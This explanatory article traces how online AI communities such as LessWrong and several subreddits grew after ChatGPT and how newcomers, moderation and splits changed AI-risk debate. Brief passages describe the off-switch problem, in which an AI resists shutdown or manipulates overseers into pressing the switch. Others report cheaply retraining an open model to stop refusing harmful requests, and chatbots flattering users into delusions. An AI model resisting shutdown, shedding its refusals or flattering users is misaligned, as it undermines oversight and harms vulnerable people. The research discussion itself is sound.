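# How the growth of online AI communities changes who takes part in debates about AI risk

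## What are online AI communities, and how fast have they grown?

Online AI communities are forums, chat servers and comment sections where people discuss artificial intelligence. Some serve researchers, some serve students or the users of a single product, and a few formed out of worry that AI could turn out very badly. Before OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, most online argument about the dangers of AI took place among a small number of researchers and forum writers. It now also takes place on forums with millions of members. Whether that growth makes the debate better or worse informed depends largely on whether people who build AI systems judge the dangers better than people who don't, and on what everyone else has added.

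### What people mean by AI risk

*AI risk* means possible harm of any size from AI systems, from a scam that uses a cloned voice to an event that kills most people. *Existential risk* means only the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Someone who posts that AI risk is overblown may be thinking of extinction while the person replying is thinking of fraud, and both could be right.

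The name of the research field, "AI safety", has the same ambiguity. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the simple definition, on which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems, fits poorly with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk. Burden et al. (2023) use a narrower meaning in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of "AI existential safety", which covers only risks at least as morally grave as human extinction.

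*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Burden et al. define it as behaviour that follows the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole. Under either definition, a system could be perfectly aligned with a fraudster, so solving alignment would still leave plenty of AI risk in the wide sense.

*P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began in comments on the forum LessWrong, according to *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising post by the head of the organisation that runs the forum. It has since spread beyond the forum, and the same post mentions Lina Khan answering a question about her p(doom) while she led the US Federal Trade Commission. People who quote a p(doom) don't always say which outcomes they count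 or by what date, so two people's numbers may not be comparable.

### Who discussed AI risk before ChatGPT

Speculation about machines that escape human control is older than the internet. Burden et al. trace one strand to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed that a machine smarter than any human could design still better machines, in an "intelligence explosion". They date the start of more formal work to the 2000s, when online communities and research centres took up the subject. Their account of that period focuses mainly on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI and later to study the problems it would pose. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* later brought the worry to a wider audience.

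The forums helped develop this work as well as hosting commentary on it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists online community-building (web forums and career advising) as one of four mechanisms by which the field developed its ideas and passed them on, alongside forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, LessWrong's head makes the stronger claim that most of the high-quality alignment research on the site appears nowhere else. That estimate comes from a fundraiser, but it fits the general picture of a small group who did part of their work on the forum. An abstract from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, describes members of this community as spread through the tech industry, academia and policy organisations.

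### Five kinds of forum

LessWrong is the main example of a forum where AI risk was an early subject. It covers human reasoning in general, but AI and its long-term effects have become its biggest topic. The other four kinds of community all have large examples on Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit, and members' votes decide which posts appear near the top.

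The Hive Index, a directory of online communities, lists r/MachineLearning as a place for data scientists and machine learning engineers. Learners use r/learnmachinelearning, which dates from 2016. The Hive Index's *r/learnmachinelearning* page shows people asking for the best textbook on the mathematics or explaining how a neural network's error signal fades. Chatbot users have r/ChatGPT, which *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) notes opened one day after ChatGPT itself. Futurists have r/singularity, named for a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast to comprehend. Its members share AI news, predictions and a lot of jokes.

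The moderators of r/MachineLearning use its description to direct beginners to r/learnmachinelearning, and anyone who wants to talk about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in every area) to r/singularity. Discussion of AGI, a subject close to the centre of the existential risk debate, is therefore directed away from the largest forum for people who build models. Someone who reads only r/MachineLearning would probably underestimate how much people talk about it.

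The kinds of people who use an online AI community can change. OpenAI's developer forum served mostly programmers until ChatGPT came out. According to *Complete and Ongoing History of the OpenAI Developer Community*, a post on that forum, students, writers, entrepreneurs and people with account problems then arrived and used it as a help desk for years.

### How fast the forums have grown

The Hive Index publishes membership figures for three of these subreddits, with monthly gains up to November 2026. Each growth rate below is the past year's gain divided by the membership at the start of that year.

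| Forum | Kind | Members | Added in a year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/MachineLearning | practitioners | 3.1 million | 82,000 | 2.7% |
| r/singularity | futurists | 4.0 million | 240,000 | 6.4% |
| r/learnmachinelearning | learners | 690,000 | 120,000 | 21% |

Size alone can't explain the differences in growth rate among the three forums, although a small forum needs fewer new members to grow by a given percentage. The learners' forum is less than a quarter the size of r/MachineLearning, the practitioner forum, but gained more members. The largest of the three, r/singularity, grew more than twice as fast as r/MachineLearning. Fewer than one in five of the new memberships across the three forums went to r/MachineLearning.

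The forums' growth rates diverged after 2023, when r/MachineLearning slowed sharply. The yearly gains listed by The Hive Index add up to about 1.5 million members for that forum at the end of 2020 and 2.8 million at the end of 2023. The series has no entries for 2021 and 2022, but the 1.3 million it lists for 2023 evidently covers all three years, because the total would otherwise be wrong. AI Expert Network's *r/MachineLearning* page also gives 2.8 million for December 2023 and attributes the figure to a Reddit company filing, which offers some support, though the page is a second-hand source. Since then the forum has grown by only about 8%, and its monthly gains fell from 8,000 in early 2026 to 5,000 in November.

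r/singularity looks completely different. The gains that The Hive Index records add up to roughly 130,000 members at the end of 2021 and 1.7 million two years later. Another 1.8 million joined in 2024 alone. The boom then faded, with 342,000 joining in 2025 and 223,000 so far in 2026, although September 2026 brought 39,000, about double a usual month. r/learnmachinelearning never had a year like 2024. It has added around 100,000 people a year since then, fairly steadily, and has grown by some 85% since the end of 2023.

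Users' forums are bigger still. The Hive Index's *12 Online Communities for GPT*, updated in June 2026, lists r/ChatGPT at 11.8 million members, nearly four times the size of r/MachineLearning. It also lists r/ArtificialInteligence (the forum's own spelling) at 2.0 million and several prompt-writing forums in the hundreds of thousands. Sherwood News' *Subpar*, apparently from 2023, gave r/ChatGPT 2.8 million members.

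LessWrong is far smaller than these communities. Its operators measure activity rather than membership. By most of their measures, activity rose four- or fivefold between 2017 and 2024, with a peak in 2023.

### Members, readers and posters

These subreddit totals include inactive accounts, because people who join and then lose interest have little reason to leave formally. In September 2025, Reddit began replacing the member count on each subreddit's page with two weekly figures, one for unique visitors and one for posts and comments that moderators had not removed (Tubefilter, 2025). Reddit said that subscriber counts often reflected a forum's age more than its current activity.

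The count also misses people, because anyone can read a public subreddit without joining it. Reddit made a similar point when it changed its figures, saying that plenty of subreddits have visitors who read but don't post, Tubefilter reported. LessWrong also draws far more visits than comments. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* credits the site's revival with about 20 million additional visitors and 100,000 comments.

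The best evidence on how many members ever post comes from Dai and colleagues, who collected posts on r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. They found 89,346 different posters, less than 1% of the forum's membership in June 2026. The median poster posted once in those three years, and only 32 people posted more than 50 times.

That 1% is too low because the researchers excluded deleted and removed posts, very short posts, and posts with fewer than two comments, which left 137,154 posts from three years. *Exploratory Data Analysis*, a student project on Reddit data, counted 145,862 posts on r/ChatGPT in the fourteen months from June 2023 to July 2024 alone, so the filters must have removed many posts. The 89,346 also excludes people who only comment. But even if the true number of posters were five times as high, they would be under 4% of members.

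The number of posts on r/ChatGPT did not rise with the number of subscribers. Dai and colleagues also found that, throughout the forum's life, about half of each day's posts came from people posting there for the first time. Few of these newcomers became regulars.

Comment counts suggest that r/ChatGPT stayed active, although Sherwood News described it as emptying out after a record day in May. Members wrote 5,800 comments that day, about 3,000 of them under a single post by a worker who had lost a job to AI. The student project's total for the following fourteen months averages roughly 4,100 comments a day, more than the 2,800 or so that the record day had outside that post, though the two sources may count comments differently. r/singularity had fewer members but produced two-thirds as many comments as r/ChatGPT over the same months. Its posts drew an average of 31 comments, compared with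 12 on r/ChatGPT, so it had more debate per post if debate means people answering one another.

Some accounts are automated, and nobody has a good count of them. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) gives indirect evidence. It uses two programs that detect machine-written text to analyze 223,775 comments from 149 subreddits, comparing forums where people seek information with a control group. After ChatGPT's release, one detector showed machine-written comments falling by 5.7% in the informational forums relative to the controls, and the other showed no clear change. This comparison can't detect a rise that affected every forum equally, so it doesn't show how much of Reddit is machine-written.

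### Practitioners and outsiders

A *practitioner* trains, adapts or deploys machine learning models as their job. An *outsider* is anyone else in the debate, such as a scholar in another field, a user, an official or a campaigner. A *newcomer* has recently joined a community and can be either. The first two terms describe a person's job and don't indicate how much they know about risk.

Many people in online AI communities fall somewhere between casual users and professionals. Hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for running AI models on one's own hardware, use open models. The developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and alter them. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes a mix of casual users, enthusiasts and industry practitioners on the forum who share datasets, tests and software.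 Its data exclude bot activity and cover 61,408 commenters who wrote 731,615 comments in less than two years, or about twelve each. A hobbyist who retrains a model at home does much of what a practitioner does, but unpaid. Hobbyists may also have seen one kind of AI risk firsthand, since people who have a model's weights can modify it until it no longer refuses any request, as the paper notes from earlier research.

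Safety theorists present the opposite puzzle. Burden et al. describe work by Nate Soares and colleagues on an AI system with an off switch. If the system places too little value on being shut down, it will resist. If it places too much value on shutdown, it has a reason to make its overseers press the switch. If its designers try to make it exactly indifferent, it may take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. This result requires mathematics but no model training. By the definition above, someone who has done only this kind of work for twenty years is an outsider. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who did as much as anyone to start the debate, are also outsiders for most purposes.

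People also move in and out of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at one such lab, OpenAI, and published one of his best-known essays on AI catastrophe on the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site. He later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. He was then an official rather than a practitioner, but he presumably kept most of what he had learned about training models, at least until the methods changed. Evan Hubinger, who wrote a much-used overview of alignment proposals for LessWrong in 2020, later joined Anthropic, another frontier lab.

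*From paperclips to bombs*, an essay on how talk of AI risk has evolved, reports that 56.5% of LessWrong's members work in computing. That could mean training a frontier model or looking after a hospital's databases, and surveys seldom include a question that would distinguish the two.

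## What happens to an online forum when many newcomers arrive?

Usenet, a worldwide system of text discussion groups that predates the web, got a wave of new university students every September. They didn't know the customs and annoyed the regulars, but eventually they learned or left. Then America Online, a commercial service for home users, gave its customers access to Usenet, and newcomers kept arriving all year. VICE's *its september forever* traces the name for this to a member, Dave Fischer, who wrote that September 1993 would go down as "the September that never ended". People now use *Eternal September* for any forum that newcomers have swamped. A Stanford course teaches a stronger version of the idea, in which the influx permanently destroys the community's norms.

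The evidence that Usenet got worse comes mostly from the memories of early users, and Fischer later doubted his own. Boing Boing (2015) reported that he remembered a world of "serious discourse" but attributed most of that impression to nostalgia. He added that an elitist clique often feels like an open community to its members.

An influx of newcomers can change who writes on a forum and who votes, and it can lead old members to leave or some members to start a new forum. Each of these changes can happen without the others, and people who complain that a forum has gone downhill seldom specify which one they mean.

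### Sudden growth on Reddit

The effects of growth are hard to study because changes in a forum can also cause it to grow. If a forum doubles in size and its posts get sillier, the sillier posts may have attracted the newcomers. Reddit unintentionally provided a way around this problem. It used to subscribe every new user automatically to a set of "default" subreddits chosen by its administrators. A subreddit added to the set gained many new subscribers, starting on a date its members hadn't chosen.

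Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) studied r/NoSleep, a Reddit forum for horror stories, in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*. The forum had just over 240,000 subscribers when Reddit made it a default in May 2014, and that number doubled in less than a month. Newcomers were bound to break its main rule, that everyone must comment as if the stories are true, because even praising a "nice story" violates it.

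The researchers interviewed twelve people, including four moderators. The interviewees generally thought the forum had coped well, and they credited about a dozen moderators, who enforced the rules strictly and coordinated in a private subreddit. Ordinary members helped by voting down rule-breaking comments until Reddit hid them. Software also flagged violations, put a reminder of the rules in the comment box and limited each person to one story a day.

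The moderators tightened the rules after the influx, and one writer told the researchers that he now contributed less as a result. He was the only former member they managed to recruit. This is a weakness of the study, as they acknowledge, because people who hated the new r/NoSleep had probably left. r/NoSleep also had the advantage that its moderators can see at a glance when a comment breaks the fiction. Moderators of a forum for careful argument about human extinction have no test that quick, and they can't ban criticism of posts the way r/NoSleep does.

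In *Better When It Was Smaller?*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of decline in ten subreddits that became defaults in 2013 or 2014, including r/NoSleep. They analysed 45.7 million comments, comparing the year before the change with a six-month transition and the year after that. The average comment score (upvotes minus downvotes) fell by about 0.35 points during the transition, then rose to 0.30 points above its old level. Complaints, identified by phrases like "shitpost", became slightly rarer. The mix of topics didn't become more like that of the rest of Reddit. Scores were higher in months when moderators removed many comments.

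Lin and colleagues found that commenters crowd onto fewer posts as a forum grows. They linked any two members who had commented on at least two of the same posts in a month, and fitted a power law to the number of links per member. They estimated that the exponent, which falls when commenters crowd onto fewer posts, shrank by about 30% for every tenfold rise in active members, so most of the crowding happens while a forum is still fairly small.

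In the blog post *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Hill and a co-author took these results as a sign that their findings about r/NoSleep apply more widely. The results do count against the idea that a flood of newcomers usually ruins a forum, but comment scores are weaker evidence of members' satisfaction than they look. A comment's score is a total, so it tends to rise when more people vote, even if comments haven't improved. Scores also rose on r/facepalm, a comparison forum that never became a default.

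The complaint rate has a similar problem. Suppose 1.2% of the regulars' comments are complaints, and then newcomers arrive who write half of all comments and never complain. The regulars could double their complaint rate to 2.4%, and the forum's overall rate would still be 1.2%. Lin and colleagues did not separate old members from new ones, and they point out that newcomers' votes might explain the recovery in scores.

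### Who votes

Newcomers can quickly come to cast most of a forum's votes. In an invented example, a forum has 1,000 regulars, who each write 10 comments and cast 50 votes a month. Then 20,000 newcomers arrive, who each write an average of half a comment and cast an average of 20 votes a month.

| Per month | Regulars | Newcomers | Regulars' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% |
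| Comments | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Votes | 50,000 | 400,000 | 11% |

The regulars still write half of what is on the forum, but they have lost most of their influence over what people see. That influence starts to shrink well before their share of the writing does. When there are 2,500 newcomers, they cast as many votes as the regulars (50,000), but the regulars still write 89% of the comments, so looking only at who writes would show little change.

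A forum can respond by giving regulars' votes more weight, as LessWrong does for its established members. If each regular's vote counts eight times, the regulars have 400,000 weighted votes and their share returns to 50%. The weight needed for an equal share is the newcomers' total votes divided by the regulars' unweighted total, so it rises as more newcomers arrive. With 40,000 newcomers, it would be sixteen. Weighting also preserves the regulars' influence whether or not their judgement is good.

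The example leaves out the timing of votes. In *the subreddit size threshold*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter complains that people who watch the queue of new posts have too much power to slant what happens next. Their votes help decide whether anyone else sees a post. Regulars therefore have more control than you would expect from 11% of the votes if they are most of the people watching the queue, and less if most of those people are enthusiastic newcomers.

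### Who writes

The largest study of who writes is about politics. Waller and Anderson's *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (2020) used 5.1 billion comments from Reddit's first fourteen years of commenting, up to 2018. It placed about 10,000 subreddits on a left-right scale based only on who commented where, not on what they wrote.

Waller and Anderson's program represents each subreddit as a list of 150 numbers, so that subreddits with similar commenters get similar lists. They took two subreddits that differ in party but are otherwise alike, r/democrats and r/Conservative, and subtracted the first list from the second to get a direction from left to right. They averaged in nine similar pairs to make the direction more reliable. A subreddit's position along this direction is its partisan score. They measured polarisation as the average distance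 of political comments from the middle of the scale, in standard deviations.

By this measure, polarisation stayed between 1.08 and 1.28 from 2012 to the end of 2015. It reached 1.86 in November 2016, the month of the US presidential election, and had not returned to its earlier range when the data ended. All of the increase came from the right. People who first commented in a political subreddit in 2016 accounted for 38% of that year's political activity. The rise in polarisation was 2.17 times what it would have been if these newcomers had matched the previous year's average, so they account for about 54% of it.

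Newcomers contributed more than their share to the shift, but earlier members moved too, all at the same time. At the peak, 11% of users had moved at least one standard deviation towards an extreme over twelve months, compared with 2 or 3% before 2016.

Waller and Anderson dated each newcomer's arrival from that person's first political comment, so many of their newcomers may have been on Reddit for years. Someone who had discussed video games for a decade and first posted about AI in 2023 would likewise count as a newcomer to the AI debate. Their method also gives each subreddit one fixed score for the whole period, so it can detect a person becoming more extreme only if they move to a more extreme subreddit.

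In some forums, the people who join write very little. In *Explain like I am a Scientist* (2020), August, Card and colleagues compared r/science with eleven other subreddits, using data from 2018. r/science had 21 million subscribers and about 600,000 comments in their data, while r/politics had 4.9 million subscribers and 14.8 million comments. Moderation explains part of that gap, because the researchers excluded comments that moderators had deleted.

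Language also seems to affect who stays. August and colleagues trained simple statistical models on comments by r/science's frequent contributors, then measured how improbable other people's comments were under those models. People who contributed only once wrote less like the regulars. Even in their first comments, people who later left wrote differently from those who stayed, which suggests that r/science selects people who can write in its style more than it teaches the style. LessWrong uses a lot of jargon, so it probably does some of this too, and it may be turning away people who know things its regulars don't.

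### Why old members leave

Old members can lose touch with a forum even without a sudden influx of newcomers. In *No Country for Old Members* (2013), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues tracked how language changed on two beer discussion sites, both more than ten years old, and how each member's language changed from first post to last. *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study, gives the example of how people referred to a beer's smell. Some wrote "aroma" and others "S", and the usual choice could change over time.

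New members didn't share the community's vocabulary at first but gradually learned it. For a while after that, they picked up other people's new expressions quickly and coined some of their own. About a third of the way through their time on the site, they mostly stopped adapting, while the community's language kept changing. This pattern held whether people stayed for one year or ten.

This may help explain why members often feel that a forum was better when it was smaller, even though Lin and colleagues found little decline. Someone who stopped adapting years ago will find the forum less and less familiar, and can easily blame the newcomers if many have joined in the meantime. Lin and colleagues wonder whether the feeling is a kind of boredom that would set in even without newcomers. The beer study doesn't settle this, because it measured vocabulary and not satisfaction.

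The rate at which people leave also determines how experienced a forum's active members are. Lin and colleagues sketch a simple model in which a fraction *p* of active members leaves each month and *c* new people become active:

active members next month = (1 − *p*) × active members now + *c*

If *c* people join a forum each month and a fraction *p* of its members leave, active membership levels off at *c*/*p*, where arrivals equal departures. With 1,000 arrivals and 10% leaving each month, the forum levels off at 10,000 active members, a tenth of them new that month. With the same arrivals but 50% leaving, it levels off at 2,000, and half are new. The second forum has only one established member per newcomer to teach the customs, compared with nine in the first. About half of each day's posts on r/ChatGPT come from first-time posters, so it looks more like the forum with high turnover.

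Who leaves a forum matters as well as how many leave. Chen and Mok (2021), in *Characterizing Growth and Decline in Online UX Communities*, studied forums for people who design user interfaces. On one of them, a question-and-answer site on the Stack Exchange network, discussion of niche, higher-level concepts declined disproportionately. This would fit with the most experienced people leaving first, but those who stayed may instead have lost interest in those subjects.

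### Splitting into new forums

Sometimes members leave a platform together. *Community fission*, a talk by Reagle, describes several subreddits that left Reddit for sites of their own, mainly because of conflict over moderation. Growth played little part. The Motte, a debate forum, left after Reddit removed a comment that the forum's moderators thought harmless. Supporters of Donald Trump moved from r/The_Donald to a separate site. Research that Reagle cites found that they became more active there and their posts more toxic.

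A split can make opinion appear to change when nobody has changed their mind. A forum might have 600 members who worry that AI could cause human extinction and 400 who don't. If 300 of the unworried members leave to start their own forum, the original goes from 60% worried to 86%, and the new one has no worried members. Anyone who surveyed only the original forum would report a large rise in concern. The founders of r/accelerate left r/singularity in a split of this general kind, over attitudes to AI progress.

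### What these studies cannot show about AI forums

The studies of default subreddits are informative because Reddit's administrators chose when the newcomers came. Nobody chose the timing for r/singularity, where ChatGPT's release brought people in and also gave everyone, including the regulars, new evidence about what AI could do. If a forum became more worried about AI in 2023, the newcomers may have been more worried than the regulars, or the regulars may have changed their minds for good reasons. Waller and Anderson have the same difficulty with the 2016 election. They can measure how much old and new members each contributed to the rise in polarisation, but they can't show what either group would have done in a less eventful year.

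Even that division would be useful for studying debates about AI. *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse* (2023) applied Waller and Anderson's method to Reddit's discussions of universal basic income, using data up to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. A study of the debate about AI risk would need later comments and a pair of forums that disagree about the danger but are otherwise alike. It would also have to deal with comments written by chatbots, which were not a serious problem for research on Reddit in 2016.

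The effect of newcomers also depends on a forum's size and subject. Reddit chose its defaults from subreddits that were already popular, and they tended to have broad appeal, like r/EarthPorn, a forum for nature pictures. HackerNoon's *How News Cycles and New Users Shake Up Reddit* cites work by Chan et al. in which sudden spikes in users disrupted small communities more than large ones. LessWrong is small and specialised, so the encouraging findings from the default subreddits may not apply to it.

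These researchers measured scores, complaints, vocabulary and where people commented, but none of them measured whether what people wrote was true. On r/NoSleep, a discussion counted as going well when everyone played along with a made-up story. A forum about AI risk could do well on all of these measures while its members were badly wrong about AI. It could also lose its old character and become more accurate, if the newcomers knew things that the regulars didn't.

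## How did forums that discuss AI risk change as they grew?

In 2021, none of LessWrong's six main subject tags covered more than 30% of posts. The number of posts tagged "AI" rose steeply from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, and AI soon dominated the front page. The AI posts mostly added to the site's other writing rather than replacing it, since posts on most other subjects kept appearing at about the same rate.

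A moderator published these counts later in 2022, along with some guesses about the cause. In April, Yudkowsky had announced a strategy of "death with dignity", on the premise that humanity would probably not survive advanced AI, and he soon followed it with a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. Two impressive models, Google's PaLM for text and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for images, came out at about the same time. Programmes that train alignment researchers were also starting to produce people who worked on alignment full time. These events all happened within a few months, so the post counts can't show which mattered most. Knowing how many of the extra posts came from new accounts would help, because Yudkowsky's essays could easily have prompted existing members to post more, while the training programmes probably brought in new members.

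Members disagreed about whether the change was a problem. One said they now read almost none of the AI posts because few cited earlier work and readers couldn't tell whether the writers knew of it. A non-technical reader found the talk of human extinction so distressing that they had hidden the AI tag and were close to blocking the whole site. Another member came mainly for the AI posts and had no complaint.

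The moderators worried that people who could contribute knowledge of other subjects would see a page full of AI posts and leave. At first they changed what the site displayed without changing who could post. They compiled a short selection of the site's founding essays, promoted old posts on other subjects, and planned to make it easier for readers to adjust how much AI content they saw.

### Newcomers and stricter rules in 2023

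In spring 2023, the moderators announced that many new members seemed drawn more by "interest in discussing AI" than by commitment to the forum's standards of argument. They cited traffic data showing that visits had doubled in a year, but otherwise relied on their own impressions. One moderator wrote that new submissions had become worse, and gave as evidence that they were downvoting many more posts.

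The moderators began holding new users' comments for approval, and they later listed rejected posts on a public page. They expected everyone to have absorbed the principles in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding essays. One moderator put the site's core readings at over half a million words, more than 33 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, though newcomers could start with a short selection. The moderators held posts about AI to a higher standard than posts on other subjects, simply because there were so many. A moderator also proposed limiting new users to one comment a day and one post a week until other members had voted for their work.

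Some members wanted an even higher bar. One said they seldom commented because so many conversations turned into explaining something from the Sequences. Another, who had joined in 2022, wished someone had pushed them to read the essays at the start. One member objected that the requirement made little sense for technical research on the inner workings of AI models. Such research often appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, which automatically copied its posts to LessWrong. When someone suggested testing newcomers on the essays, another member replied that a test would mostly measure whether people could talk as if they had understood the essays.

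### Repeated objections and lost dissent

Much of the moderators' frustration came from arguments they had already answered many times. A common one is that people can just unplug a dangerous AI. Another is that people could build an AI that does nothing. One moderator's standard reply was that this is a very expensive rock, and that other people will still build AIs that do things. A newcomer raising such a point for the first time needs only a minute, while the regulars may have answered it a hundred times. Answering again leaves them less time for anything new, but a newcomer who gets no reply may reasonably conclude that they have no answer.

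One member proposed that newcomers should feel free to challenge the forum's basic assumptions but shouldn't repeat arguments that regulars have already rebutted at length. This distinction sounds right in principle but is hard to apply, because moderators have to decide quickly, and a sound objection to a standard reply often looks at first like the mistake the reply was written to correct.

Suppose 1,000 newcomers each submit a post, and 20 of the posts contain sound criticism that is new to the forum. The moderators reject 90% of the weak posts but also mistakenly reject 30% of the sound ones, so they publish 98 weak posts and 14 sound ones. The proportion of sound posts rises from 2% to 12.5%, which is a big improvement for readers. But the forum also loses six sound criticisms, which probably come more often from people who don't write like the regulars or who reject an assumption that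 the moderators share.

The moderators recognised this danger. One wrote that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and mentioned groupthink. LessWrong lets some authors ban people from commenting on their posts, and members soon pointed out that the writer of a well-known guide to good discussion had banned several of its critics. One member argued that the forum shouldn't adopt the guide as policy when those critics couldn't reply to it there. A moderator agreed that any official version should be open to everyone's comments, although the moderators would still make the final decision.

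People whom a forum rejects have less chance to make their case. One newcomer whom LessWrong had rejected posted *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive* on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has many of the same members. The newcomer wondered how many others had been rejected, and argued that diversity of opinion is an advantage that gatekeeping wastes. This is one person's complaint, and a rejected writer is unlikely to be neutral. But LessWrong, unlike most forums, publishes a list of rejected posts, so anyone can look for good criticism among them.

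In late 2023, a moderator asked members how they felt about the site. Several complained of groupthink or of newcomers who didn't understand its methods, and one thought mediocre posts about AI got votes too easily. Others called it the best place for discussion on the internet. The complaints may not mean that the site had got worse. One member had spent two years reading the best old posts and had nearly run out of them. The member noticed that this made the site seem to be declining, since good new posts arrived more slowly than the member could read them.

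### From superintelligence to misuse

*From paperclips to bombs* analysed 884 LessWrong posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. The researchers first read a sample closely and found two ways of writing about danger.

In "abstract" posts, people reason about the dangers of future AI systems escaping human control, mostly existential risk. "Tangible" posts are about people misusing systems that already exist. One of these reported that less than $200 and a single graphics processor were enough to retrain Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, to stop refusing harmful requests.

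To classify the rest, the researchers wrote 32 typical sentences for each kind of post. A program converted these sentences and the posts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then assigned each post to the kind whose sentences it most resembled. On a test set of 40 posts, the program matched the researchers' agreed answer 85% of the time. This is a good result for a hard task, since two researchers working separately agreed only about 80% of the time.

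The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% after it, though abstract posts remained the majority. The researchers thought these figures probably overstated the change, because many posts mix the two kinds and the program had to pick one. When they also placed posts on a continuous scale and dropped the most ambiguous ones, the average moved towards tangible risk by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate shift.

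They found a smaller shift, 0.29 standard deviations, when they compared posts from before and after OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. But the two comparisons appear to use largely the same posts, and most of the "before GPT-4" posts also predate ChatGPT, so the second result is weak evidence that GPT-4 had a separate effect.

The researchers also concluded that most authors write across the whole range and that the forum hadn't split into camps. They reported that 94% of authors had written posts of both kinds when they counted nearly every post, but only 2.3% had when they counted just the clearest posts. The 94% is hard to believe as a share of all authors. Before cleaning, the collection contained 901 posts by 454 people, or about two each, so nearly everyone would have had to write exactly two posts, one of each kind. Perhaps the figure covers only people who wrote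 several posts. The 2.3% could be misleadingly low, because few authors have two posts left once the ambiguous ones are removed. The many single posts that discuss both kinds of danger are better evidence against separate camps.

The study doesn't separate newcomers from regulars, so it can't show which group caused the shift towards tangible risk. It does suggest that the moderators' account of 2023, in which newcomers arrived with weak versions of old arguments, is incomplete, because a growing share of that year's posts dealt with things somebody had tried.

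### Offshoots on Reddit

LessWrong tried to keep one forum together by filtering what appeared on it, whereas Reddit users who dislike a forum can easily start another. An early specialist offshoot, r/mlscaling, started in 2020, soon after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 showed how much a model could gain from greater size. *ML Scaling Subreddit*, the forum's founding description, limits it to research with very large models and compares this work to high energy physics, because both need big investments and specialised methods.

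r/mlscaling is narrow in its methods but not in its questions. Its list of topics includes how large models work, who will pay for them and what the global consequences will be. A practitioner could discuss there both how a model was trained and what it might do to the world, without being sent to r/singularity for the second subject.

According to Latin Times (2025), the founders of r/accelerate meant it as a pro-AI alternative to forums they found too sceptical, such as r/singularity and r/Futurology. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, a directory page, lists a similar forum with 30,911 members that openly excludes "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs" (a "decel" wants AI progress to slow down), and another with 125 members that also excludes neutral people. These forums are tiny next to r/singularity, which has four million members, so losing those members can't have changed the balance of opinion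 there much unless they had been unusually active.

In 2025, r/accelerate's moderators also excluded some AI enthusiasts. They announced that they had banned over 100 people who believed, after long conversations with chatbots, that they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. In 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, a moderator called language models "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines", meaning that they flatter people and so strengthen unstable beliefs. Latin Times noted that OpenAI had recently admitted that a version of its GPT-4o model was too flattering.

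The moderators could count bans, but they had to judge whether strangers were deluded from their posts. An "uptick" over a month could mean that more users were deluded, that more deluded users were finding this forum, or that moderators had learned what to look for. Still, harm to users' mental health is an AI risk in the broad sense, and people who had gathered to celebrate AI, with no obvious reason to exaggerate, were among the first to report it.

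### Technical and non-technical forums

In *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) compared how different parts of Reddit talked about AI in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits. For their main comparison, they took the ten subreddits with the most comments and labelled seven as "tech-centric" based on their names and descriptions. They used ChatGPT to mark each comment as positive, negative or neutral.

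| Forum | Comments | Authors | Label | More comments were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/singularity | 6,797 | 2,674 | tech | positive |
| r/technology | 2,440 | 1,864 | tech | negative |
| r/ArtificialInteligence | 1,761 | 846 | tech | positive |
| r/Futurology | 1,498 | 1,020 | non-tech | negative |
| r/artificial | 1,259 | 727 | tech | negative |
| r/aiwars | 1,227 | 249 | tech | negative |
| r/OpenAI | 1,177 | 736 | tech | positive |
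| r/wallstreetbets | 1,087 | 740 | non-tech | positive |
| r/ChatGPT | 853 | 593 | tech | positive |
| r/slatestarcodex | 665 | 275 | non-tech | negative |

Users of the tech forums wrote more about AI's technical progress, while users of r/Futurology and r/wallstreetbets, a forum for amateur investors, wrote more about social effects such as job losses. Across all 388 subreddits, the most common topic was whether AI could be conscious or intelligent, with 1,488 comments. None of the ten most common topics was specifically about existential risk, although some comments on AGI or on AI's effect on society may have mentioned it.

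Qi and colleagues also reported that the tech forums were more polarised, and this became the headline finding. In a University of Rochester press release about the study, *Who is more polarized about AI* (2024), the lead researcher said the tech community's opinions were "either strongly positive or strongly negative". He thought this came from personal knowledge of the issues.

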